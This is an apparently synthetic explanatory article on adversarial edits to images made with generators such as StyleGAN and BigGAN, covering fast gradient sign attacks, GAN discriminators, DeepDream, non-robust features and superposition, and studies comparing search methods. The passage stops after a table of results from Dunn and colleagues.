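# Adversarial artifacts in generator-based image edits, and the discriminators trained to suppress them

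## What happens when an image generator is optimised to fool a classifier?

An adversarial edit changes a photograph so that an image classifier gives a different answer while people still see the same thing in the picture. Researchers make such edits to find out where classifiers fail. The oldest kind shifts pixels by amounts too small to notice. A newer kind uses an image generator, a network that can draw whole objects and scenes, to try to make changes a person could name, such as a different colour or a missing part. Often the optimisation instead produces adversarial artifacts, such as false texture, stray eyes and bits of animals, which don't belong in the scene but change the classifier's score. One remedy is to add a discriminator, a second network that scores how real an image looks. How well this works depends largely on how engineers train the discriminator and whether it keeps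 learning.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns one score per class. In much of this research, the classes come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with a thousand categories, from dog breeds to paper towels. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training algorithm uses the gradient, which is a list of how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little.

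The same calculation works on pixels. Hold the weights still, compute how the loss responds to each pixel, move the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and the picture drifts towards a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change of this sort could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. An image altered in this way is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then gave a recipe that needs only one step, the fast gradient sign method:

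$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the loss. The method changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example that made the method famous, in which the classifier labels an altered image of a panda "gibbon".

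In the lecture *Optimizing inputs*, Fleuret follows a slower attack step by step, starting from an image of a Weimaraner, a grey hunting dog. The classifier labels the image "Labrador retriever" after two steps, "brush kangaroo" after five and "sundial" after seven. The total change, measured as a length in pixel space, is about one per cent of the image, and people cannot see it. Fleuret also tried 1,000 random changes twice as long as an adversarial one, and none of them altered the label. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, and only the gradient gives that direction.

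Even untrained networks can have adversarial examples. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that convolutional networks (the standard design for images) with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ from an input $x$ with $d$ values. They also proved that a single gradient step reaches one. Their proof requires some conditions on the network's shape and does not cover trained classifiers.

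### Generators and discriminators

An image generator turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2022) describes how StyleGAN-XL, a generator trained on ImageNet, does this in two stages. One network converts 64 random numbers and a class label into a "style code" of 27 × 512 numbers, and another converts the style code, plus some noise, into an image 256 pixels wide and high. A small change to the code can alter the shape or colouring of an entire object, not just a single pixel. To edit an existing photograph, the researcher first searches for the code whose image comes closest to it, a step called inversion, which usually gives an imperfect match.

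StyleGAN-XL belongs to the family of generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a random code $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real data. They share one objective:

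$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term, an average over real images, is high when the discriminator scores them near 1. The second, an average over generated images, is high when the discriminator scores them near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the total and the generator's weights to lower it. The generator affects only the second term, so it can lower the total only by producing images that the discriminator scores as real. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, each improving in response to the other.

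In practice the two take turns: one or more updates of the discriminator on a fresh batch of real and generated images, then one update of the generator. Early on, when generated images are easy to reject, the second term gives the generator almost no gradient, so the paper recommends raising $\log D(G(z))$ instead. For any fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

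where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ measure how likely the data and the generator are to yield the image $x$. If the generator matches the data perfectly, this equals one half everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than guess. The paper proves that training converges to that point under ideal conditions. Real networks do not meet them, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains: the proof treats the two players as functions that training can reshape freely, while actual training adjusts weights, and the convexity on which the proof depends is then gone.

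The formula determines the discriminator's score only for images that could come from the data or the generator. For any other image, both likelihoods are zero and the training objective doesn't constrain the score. This matters for edits because an optimiser that pushes a generator away from its usual output may produce such images.

### Three terms, and several things to vary

Most generator-based edits fit one template. Given a photograph $x$, a target classifier $C$ and a wrong label $t$, look for an edited image $x'$ that minimises

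$$\ell\big(C(x'), t\big) + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, r(x')$$

The first term, $\ell$, is the classifier's loss with respect to the wrong label, so lowering it pushes the classifier towards that label. The second, $d$, keeps the edit close to the original. It can measure pixel differences or a perceptual distance, which compares the activations the two images produce in another network. Some methods replace $d$ with a hard limit on the size of the edit. The third, $r$, penalises images that do not look real. It usually relies on the discriminator and can be $r(x') = -\log D(x')$, which grows as the discriminator's score falls. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative importance of the terms.

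Without the closeness term, the optimiser could replace the dog with a realistic picture of a sundial, which the classifier would label correctly. The realism term discourages it from covering the dog with whatever texture changes the classifier's score most easily. Adversarial Pivotal Tuning, the method of Christensen and colleagues, uses all three terms.

The template leaves open what the optimiser may actually adjust, and methods differ widely here.

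- It can adjust the pixels. A colour image 256 pixels on a side has 196,608 values, and if each is free then any image is within reach, including ones that no camera would ever produce.
- It can adjust the latent code and leave the generator alone. The attack in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) starts from an image's style and noise values and usually needs between 2 and 10 gradient steps before the classifier errs.
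- It can adjust activations inside the generator, the intermediate values between code and image. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, do this with a generator named BigGAN. In one version the altered generator draws a small patch, by default a sixteenth of the picture, which they insert into ordinary photographs. Their objective penalises fine-grained noise and can include a discriminator's verdict on the patch.
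- It can adjust the generator's weights. Christensen and colleagues find a code for the photograph, hold it fixed, and retune the network around it.
- It can train a separate network, once, to edit any image in a single pass. Casper and colleagues list a series of earlier attacks of this type, in which a generator or autoencoder learns to output small perturbations for natural images. Training costs more at the start, and each edit afterwards is cheap.

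A generator trained on photographs can still produce edits that do not look like photographs. *Paint by Word* (2021) shows this in a neighbouring task, matching an image to a caption. It pairs StyleGAN2, here trained on pictures of birds, with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a text. After several minutes of gradient-based optimisation, the image scored well but had many plainly synthetic artifacts and did not resemble a photo of a bird. The paper treats this as an adversarial attack, since it is not hard, when optimising a single image, to find a point where the generator and the scoring network both fail.

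### DeepDream

People who see such images tend to reach for the word "DeepDream". The name comes from a program that Google released in the summer of 2015, and Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, described the technique behind it. It is a case of activation maximisation, which means changing an input so as to raise the activity of some chosen part of a network. Written as an update rule,

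$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\, \nabla_x f(x_k)$$

where $f$ is the activity in question and $\eta$ the size of the step. If $f$ is the score for "banana" and the starting point is random noise, the image drifts towards bananas, though Mordvintsev and colleagues found that this works poorly unless a further constraint makes neighbouring pixels vary together, as they do in photographs.

DeepDream starts from a photograph instead and has no target class. The user feeds the picture to a trained classifier and picks a layer. The program computes which pixel changes would strengthen whatever that layer is already responding to, applies them, and feeds the result back in. For example, a cloud that faintly resembles a bird weakly activates the parts of the network that respond to birds. The first update makes the cloud slightly more bird-like, the response grows, and after enough rounds a detailed bird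 appears in the sky. What appears depends on the layer. Early layers respond to edges and their orientation, so amplifying them produces strokes and ornament. Later layers respond to object parts and whole objects, so amplifying them produces animals and buildings.

The network behind the best-known DeepDream images had trained mostly on animals, and it filled clouds with hybrids labelled "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish". Towers and pagodas appeared along horizons. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) describes a picture of a plate of meatballs that DeepDream turned into dog heads. The original and altered pictures look alike from a distance, but up close the altered one is full of eyes, scales and insect legs. Running DeepDream for longer makes the change much more obvious.

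Maximising a class score has similar effects. Fleuret's examples contain many correct parts of the requested object, but in the wrong number and arrangement, along with things that often appear near it. His "king crab" has legs, but also rectangular shapes that probably come from restaurant tables and chairs. Google's dumbbells had a muscular arm attached. Nothing in the procedure favours realism, and Fleuret uses height to explain why. A person three metres tall is more likely to be a man than a person two metres tall is, but nobody is three metres tall.

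DeepDream uses only the first term of the three-term objective, with a layer's activity as the target instead of a wrong label. This is why artifacts in generated edits can look so much like DeepDream images. The method also works on networks other than classifiers. *Discriminator Synthesis* (2021) applied it to StyleGAN2's discriminator as an art project, showing that the gradients of a network meant to judge realism can also be used to alter images.

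Still, "DeepDream-like" describes how an image looks. The term has no measured threshold, and it leaves out artifacts that look different. Casper and colleagues note that ordinary pixel-level attacks look to people like random or mildly textured noise, with no eyes or fur, and such noise changes a classifier's output just as effectively.

### Adversarial edits and counterfactual edits

Some people optimise an image against a classifier to explain its decisions rather than to fool it. They make a counterfactual edit, a small, realistic change meant to show what would have to be different for the classifier to give another answer. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates the contrast with a bank's automated lending system. A rejected applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more in yearly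 salary and one fewer outstanding loan, which is a counterfactual explanation. She might also discover that claiming two more pets than she owns gets the loan approved, which is an adversarial example.

The same optimisation can produce a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example, since each is a nearby input that gets a different answer from the classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning, notes that the techniques for generating them on deep networks already existed under the name of adversarial perturbations. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*,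 make the strongest claim, that the two are formally equivalent and differ in whether the change means anything to a person.

Freiesleben disagrees, arguing from the case of a classifier that is never wrong. For an image of a 3, the nearest image that this classifier labels 9 is a counterfactual, and it will be an image of a 9. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because it makes no mistakes to exploit. So an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A counterfactual must also be as close to the original as possible, since any unnecessary change will look like part of the reason for the new label. If an edit lengthens a bird's beak and also darkens the sky, a reader may think that the sky mattered.

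Freiesleben seems to be right about the definition. For photographs, though, Browne and Swift identify the practical difficulty, which is that an optimiser can satisfy the mathematics of either task with a pattern that nobody can describe.

Such a pattern causes different problems in adversarial and counterfactual edits. In an adversarial edit, the classifier has made a mistake, but the tester wanted to know whether a plausible variation of the scene would cause one, and a dog with scales isn't plausible. The experiment only repeats, with more effort, what pixel noise showed in 2013. If the artifact is so heavy that people no longer see a dog, the classifier may not even have made a mistake. A counterfactual edit is meant to show what would have to differ in a bird for the classifier to name another species. A film of texture over one wing may be an accurate answer, but it isn't something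 a bird could have. Worse, if the texture resembles a marking, the reader may come away with a clear but wrong explanation.

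## Why does the optimisation find artifacts before meaningful changes?

An optimiser that edits an image to change a classifier's score favours whatever change moves the score most for a given distance, whether or not a person could name that change. Faint patterns are often the most efficient choice, partly because the classifier has learned to use them and partly because thousands of weak patterns together can outweigh a single visible attribute. The search also reaches rare failures that ordinary training never corrected, and it can lead the generator to produce images unlike those it learned to produce.

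### Classifiers learn patterns that people don't notice

Ordinary classifier training aims at accuracy and nothing else. If some faint texture is more common in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs, using it lowers the loss, just as using the shape of the ears does. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built an explanation of adversarial examples on this point. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and with $f$ scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

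$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, such as all those below a certain length. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. The shape of an ear probably meets both, since a tiny change to the pixels can't remove an ear. A faint texture fails the second, because an equally faint texture of the opposite kind reverses it. The usual training loss depends only on the first condition, so training with it doesn't favour ears over faint textures.

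To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and his co-authors built a training set that looks wrongly labelled. For each image, they picked a target class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a standard classifier predicted that class, and then relabelled the image to match. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat", and almost nothing except the perturbation connected it to that label.

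They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. It was right 87.9% of the time on a reduced version of ImageNet. Classifiers trained on the original data reached 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively.

A harder version of the experiment chose the target class by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". During training, visible features predicted the labels just as well as the perturbations did, but a classifier that learned what dogs look like from this training set would call real dogs cats. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 43.7% and 64.4%, but the classifiers had clearly still learned a good deal from the perturbations.

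An artifact in an adversarial edit can therefore be something the classifier relies on. When an optimiser covers a dog in faint cat texture, the classifier may be responding exactly as it was trained to. This also helps explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data tend to pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, and the designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

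These results have held up fairly well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several research groups, some sceptical at first, replicated and extended the experiments in the online journal *Distill*. One of the researchers, Gabriel Goh, found that visible features leaking into the randomly labelled images could account for a small part of the accuracy. Another, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have causes besides the one they propose.

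There is more disagreement about whether these patterns count as features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a broader test, in which a feature must be useful across different ways of training a network. That is a reasonable test of whether a pattern reflects something general about images. For adversarial edits, the narrower test matters more because the target classifier is usually trained with supervision.

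Non-robust features can be related to what people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes some that respond to small, meaningless-looking patterns but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. Others respond to quirks of the dataset that are independent of robust features. Entanglement may partly explain why some artifacts look vaguely like fur or eyes while others look like noise.

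### Many weak effects add up

A single faint pattern has little influence on a classifier, but an image can hold many of them, and their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues, who devised the fast gradient sign method, worked this out for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have an average size of $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score will raise it by $\epsilon m n$. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only $\epsilon$.

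In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A perturbation of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised it to 99%. People could still read the digits, and the perturbation didn't look related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

A small example shows what happens when an optimiser can choose between a visible attribute and many textures. Let the classifier's score depend on one visible attribute $v$, with weight 1, and on 10,000 faint texture coordinates $t_1, \dots, t_{10{,}000}$, each with weight 0.02. To change the answer, the edit must move the score by 4:

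$$\Delta v + 0.02 \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} \Delta t_i = 4$$

The attribute has fifty times the weight of any single texture. But the shortest edit that meets this condition moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight, and its length is the required change divided by the length of the weight vector:

$$\|w\| = \sqrt{1^2 + 10{,}000 \times 0.02^2} = \sqrt{5}, \qquad \text{length} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.79$$

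The visible attribute moves by 0.8 and contributes 0.8 of the 4 points, or 20%. The texture coordinates each move by only 0.016, but together they contribute the other 3.2 points.

| Edit | Visible attribute moves by | Each texture coordinate moves by | Length of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible attribute only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Textures only | 0 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Shortest edit | 0.8 | 0.016 | 1.79 |

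An edit that used only the visible attribute would be more than twice as long as the shortest one. Removing the distance limit doesn't help at the start of the search either, because the gradient points in the same direction as the shortest edit. The fast gradient sign method does worse still. It would move every coordinate by the same amount, about 0.02, and get only 0.5% of the score change from the visible attribute.

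This toy example is linear and uses invented numbers. Real classifiers aren't linear, and real images don't divide neatly into an attribute and a list of independent textures. In the example, the artifact textures contribute more of the change than the attribute only because their squared weights add up to more than the attribute's squared weight. If each texture had a weight of 0.002, the visible attribute would supply about 96% of the change.

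*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account by tracing a network's exact behaviour along straight lines through image space. Even close to an image, the network was markedly non-linear, and more so in the fast-gradient-sign direction than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind Goodfellow's explanation. A gradient search can still add up many weak effects, because it takes short steps and recalculates the effect of every coordinate at each one as those effects change.

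Since 2025, several papers have looked for the same kind of adding up inside the network. They start from superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them separate. If each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. On ordinary images this interference stays small because only a few features are active at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can activate many interfering features slightly, so that their effects on one target feature add up:

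$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta_i \, \epsilon_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is how strongly the attacker activates feature $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is how much that feature's direction overlaps with the target's. This has the same form as the texture example, with overlaps in place of weights.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. They trained 30 of these networks on data with different degrees of sparsity, which controls how much superposition a network learns. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Training the networks on adversarial examples made them more robust and reduced superposition.

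The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. No one can directly set the amount of superposition in such a network, so the experiment could only compare versions with different amounts of adversarial training. A second network reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which is an indirect sign of less superposition. This result is suggestive, but it doesn't show that superposition causes adversarial examples in real classifiers.

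Image classifiers probably have some interference between features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from only 512 numbers, and that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural images never produce. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this work to that of Ilyas and colleagues, arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent and so reduces superposition. The dropped features also interfered more with others, on average, than the ones the network kept. If that is right, non-robust features and superposition are two parts of one explanation. These papers study perturbations rather than edits made with a generator, so they help explain only the classifier's contribution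 to the problem.

### Training covers the average case and the search looks for the worst

A network with low test error can still fail on images that an optimiser can find. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* illustrates this with an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric, high-dimensional spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random samples. But its decision boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so some points on the spheres had to be misclassified. Random sampling had almost no chance of finding them, while an optimiser that follows the gradient moves directly towards them.

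With an image generator in the loop, there are two networks that can fail, as with the unrealistic bird in *Paint by Word*. To produce it, David Bau, Alex Andonian and their colleagues searched for the latent code $z$ that solves

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; C(G(z), t)$$

where $G$ is StyleGAN2 and $C$ is CLIP's score for the image and the text $t$. The text was "A photo of a yellow bird flying through the air." The search changed only the latent code and left both networks as they were.

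Bau and his co-authors first used Adam, a standard gradient method. The score improved quickly and steadily, but the picture looked less and less like a flying bird the longer the optimisation ran. They explain that training had given each of the two networks good behaviour on average over many images, but had guaranteed nothing about any single image.

They then replaced Adam with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which uses no gradients, and kept the same networks. CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped distribution over latent codes, draws a batch of codes from it, scores the resulting images, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the codes that scored best. This favours regions where codes score well on average over isolated codes whose high scores depend on a coincidence that nearby codes don't share. In the same time, CMA-ES reached lower CLIP scores than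 Adam, but its images looked more like birds.

To measure the difference, the team used 500 written descriptions of birds and a StyleGAN2 trained on a different set of bird photographs. Three crowd workers compared each pair of images. They judged the CMA-ES image to fit the description better in 66.2% of comparisons and to look more realistic in 75.2%.

Both methods used the same generator and scoring network, so the gap must come from the search, which is therefore one cause of artifacts. It is harder to say how large a cause. The version labelled CMA-ES ran CMA-ES first and Adam afterwards, which suggests that gradient search does less harm when it starts from a good point. The team also did not compare images with equal CLIP scores, so some of the extra realism may have come from optimising less hard. In that case, a long enough CMA-ES run might produce the same artifacts.

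A second study in *Paint by Word* found that colour was easier to change than shape. The team made 3,000 edits to beds in generated bedroom pictures, using 50 words for colours, textures, styles, states and shapes, and two people judged each edit. Both judges agreed that the edited picture fitted the word better in 72.8% of colour edits, but in only 31.7% of shape edits. Colour edits also lost the most realism. Both judges found the edited picture less realistic than the original in 48.8% of colour edits, against 27.2% of shape edits. Some of these pictures had visible defects, such as blurred colour. Others had no obvious flaw, but the bed was unusual for the room, like a gold bed in a cream-coloured bedroom.

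Newer work repeats the comparison on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The starting noise acts as a latent code. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) examined a method that uses gradients to optimise this noise for a higher score from a reward model, a network that rates generated images. As the number of optimisation steps grew, unnatural noise appeared in finely textured parts of the picture. The paper attributes this to the reward models' excessive sensitivity to fine, non-robust detail. Ilyas and colleagues gave a similar explanation for classifiers.

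Avoiding gradients doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) warns that even random search, which generates many images and keeps the one with the best score, can overfit to the scoring network's biases. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), gradient search improved faster than a gradient-free method but had no significant advantage once both had more computation. Gradients may sometimes only help the search reach the same result sooner.

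The objective matters as well as the optimisation path. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that if the only aim is to maximise the expected score, the best generator produces only the highest-scoring image, whatever algorithm trains it. The proof shows only that variety disappears, although the paper treats it as proof that reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure, is inevitable. Whether the remaining image is an artifact depends on the scoring network, but it probably is if that network is a classifier that relies on non-robust features.

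### The generator can leave its training distribution

A generator is supposed to prevent much of this, since it learned to draw from photographs. It does help a good deal. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used one for activation maximisation, the technique behind DeepDream. Earlier methods had adjusted pixels freely and often produced images that excited a network strongly but looked like nothing. Nguyen and his co-authors instead searched over a code of 4,096 numbers, which a generator turned into an image. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. A discriminator had taken part in the generator's training but played no part in the search. The objective was

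$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\|\big)$$

where $\Phi_h$ is the activity of the chosen unit, $G(y)$ the image drawn from code $y$, and $\lambda = 0.005$ the weight of a small penalty on long codes. The results were the most realistic that anyone had obtained by activation maximisation at the time. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a later survey, also describes a great improvement over searching in pixel space.

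However, the generator alone did not keep the images realistic. Nguyen and colleagues measured the range that each number in the code takes for real photographs and clipped the search to values within it. This crude limit improved the images substantially, which implies that the same generator produces worse images from codes outside the normal range. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so the activation could not be used to detect bad images.

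Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced images full of repeated fragments, while codes from its later, fully connected layers produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small region of the picture. The search would then tune each region separately, with no constraint on how many robins appear in the whole picture. Convolutional codes are also larger, which may have made the search harder. Either explanation would apply to methods that edit activations inside a generator, because they also give the optimiser many local controls.

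A generator that produces realistic images may also hide what the classifier has learned. Ilyas and colleagues criticise methods that impose assumptions about natural images on explanations of a classifier, because these methods filter out patterns that the classifier uses but people find meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier tested a version of this problem by training classifiers on a mixture of ordinary photographs and altered ones. Some of the altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order, some had swapped colour channels and some were blurred. When they maximised the units for the altered classes, the same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, so it didn't force everything to look natural. But people can easily see these alterations, so the test doesn't answer the objection about patterns too faint to notice.

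The altered classes also show that a generator trained on normal photographs can produce abnormal images when the optimiser steers it towards them. But the optimisation doesn't cause every odd image. Nguyen's visualisations of dog classes often showed blobs of fur instead of a dog on four legs. Only about 4% of the Irish terrier photographs in ImageNet showed the dog in a standard full-body pose. When the researchers moved these into a separate class and retrained the classifier, the visualisations for that class showed terriers standing on their feet. In this case, the blobs reflected the training photographs fairly accurately.

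In a diffusion model, where the code is the starting noise, we can see more exactly how it goes wrong. Training draws this noise from a standard bell curve, and in high dimensions such noise varies very little in some respects. For example, a vector of 10,000 independent draws almost always has a length close to 100. An optimiser can easily produce a vector with a different length, or one with regular patterns that random draws would almost never contain. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) identifies this as a critical cause of artifacts. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its errors grow and the image leaves the range of the training data. In one of the paper's examples, all the generated samples had left that range after 1,000 gradient steps.

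Distance in the code is a poor guide to distance between images, so keeping the code close to where it started may not keep the image close to the original. *MIRA* (2025) shows that tiny changes to a diffusion model's starting noise can produce markedly different images for the same text. It argues that limiting changes to the noise is therefore not enough, and that a method has to limit the change in the images themselves.

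Editing methods that alter the generator's internals have even more freedom. *Paint by Word* splits the generator's internal activations into a part under the user's brushstroke and a part outside it, and optimises only the first, so that one object changes and the rest of the scene stays the same. This works because the split generator can draw images that the original can't, but that freedom also removes some of the protection the original offered. When asked for a blue fire engine, which the training photographs didn't include, the method could turn parts of the vehicle blue, but attempts to make the whole vehicle blue introduced distortions. Changing the generator's weights gives the most freedom. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator was retrained against a fixed reward model, with nothing anchoring it to real data. Its output began to blur after about 15 steps and had grid-like artifacts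 by step 24.

### Matching a classifier's activations can also leave patterns

Artifacts can appear even when nobody is trying to change a classifier's answer. In *Discriminative Regularization for Generative Models*, Lamb, Dumoulin and Courville (2016) wanted to sharpen the output of variational autoencoders, generators that learn by compressing images into a code and reconstructing them. These networks usually learn to minimise the squared error of each pixel, which tends to make their images blurry. Lamb and his co-authors also trained them to make each reconstruction produce similar activations to the original in the hidden layers of a trained classifier.

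The images became sharper, and objects and faces became easier to recognise, but unnatural patterns appeared that the standard autoencoder didn't produce. On a collection of faces, the patterns were mostly in the background. On CIFAR-10, they affected nearly every generated image to some extent. The researchers saw none on photographs of house numbers.

An autoencoder that is unsure about details averages over the possibilities, which normally gives blurry pixels. Lamb and colleagues suspected that when the loss compares activations, the averaging gives blurry activations instead. An image that produces blurry activations may contain a strange texture rather than look blurry.

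To test whether blurred activations could cause the unexplained patterns, the researchers trained a simpler autoencoder on 100 images and passed both the originals and the reconstructions through the first two layers of the classifier. When the reconstructions had to match the original activations, they came out almost perfect. When they had to match blurred versions of those activations, patterns like the unexplained ones appeared. So blurred activations are enough to cause such patterns, though the test can't rule out other causes in the full model.

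This matters for edits because the closeness term in the objective often compares activations in a trained network too. If an image can nearly match a photograph's activations and still contain strange texture, the closeness term may fail to penalise some artifacts.

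## How can an artifact be told apart from a meaningful edit?

No automatic score reliably separates an artifact from a meaningful edit. The common scores measure whether an edited image stays close to the original, resembles other photographs or fools a second classifier, and an artifact can do well on all of them. People are better judges, but they may name something in the picture that has no effect on the classifier. The most convincing test is to paste a natural example of the feature a person named into a photograph and check whether the classifier makes the same mistake. This works only for features someone can cut out and paste.

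### Edits range from whole scenes to a few pixels

A sharp test would need a sharp boundary between meaningful and meaningless changes, and there doesn't seem to be one. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, altered images at different stages of their generation. Their generator, BigGAN, builds an image through a series of layers, and they added a perturbation to the output of each layer before passing it on:

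$$g_i'(a_{i-1}) = g_i(a_{i-1}) + \sigma_i \odot p_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the $i$-th layer, $a_{i-1}$ are the activations it receives, and $p_i$ is the perturbation. The factor $\sigma_i$ measures how much each activation normally varies, and keeps activations with a small range from changing disproportionately.

For each image, the team picked a wrong label at random and used gradient descent to find perturbations that made the classifier predict it. They kept the perturbations fairly small by capping their total size, starting at 1 and raising the cap slightly after every step until the classifier predicted the wrong label.

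Perturbing early layers changed the shape of objects or the setting, while perturbing later layers changed texture and, at the finest level, clusters of a few pixels. One edit made the classifier label a volcano "goldfish" by darkening the sky, starting an eruption, slightly flattening the slope and adding a rocky outcrop. Another changed a robin's label to "keyboard" by making the light and dark patterns in the undergrowth more regular. A third changed a mountain tent's label to "Norwich terrier", partly by adding a dog-shaped rock formation. People can name all of these changes, but the dog-shaped rock also resembles something from a DeepDream picture.

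Dunn and colleagues ran the search on four classifiers, with all layers free to change and then with only the first, middle or last six. Two had ordinary training, and the other two were robust classifiers, trained on adversarially perturbed images. They computed at least 240 examples for each combination of classifier and layers. One person, who didn't know the purpose of the study, judged whether each image showed the stated class, something else, something unclear or nothing meaningful. The averages below leave out images that no longer showed the original class. A larger average means the classifier was harder to fool.

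| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| Robust ResNet50, first version | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| Robust ResNet50, second version | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

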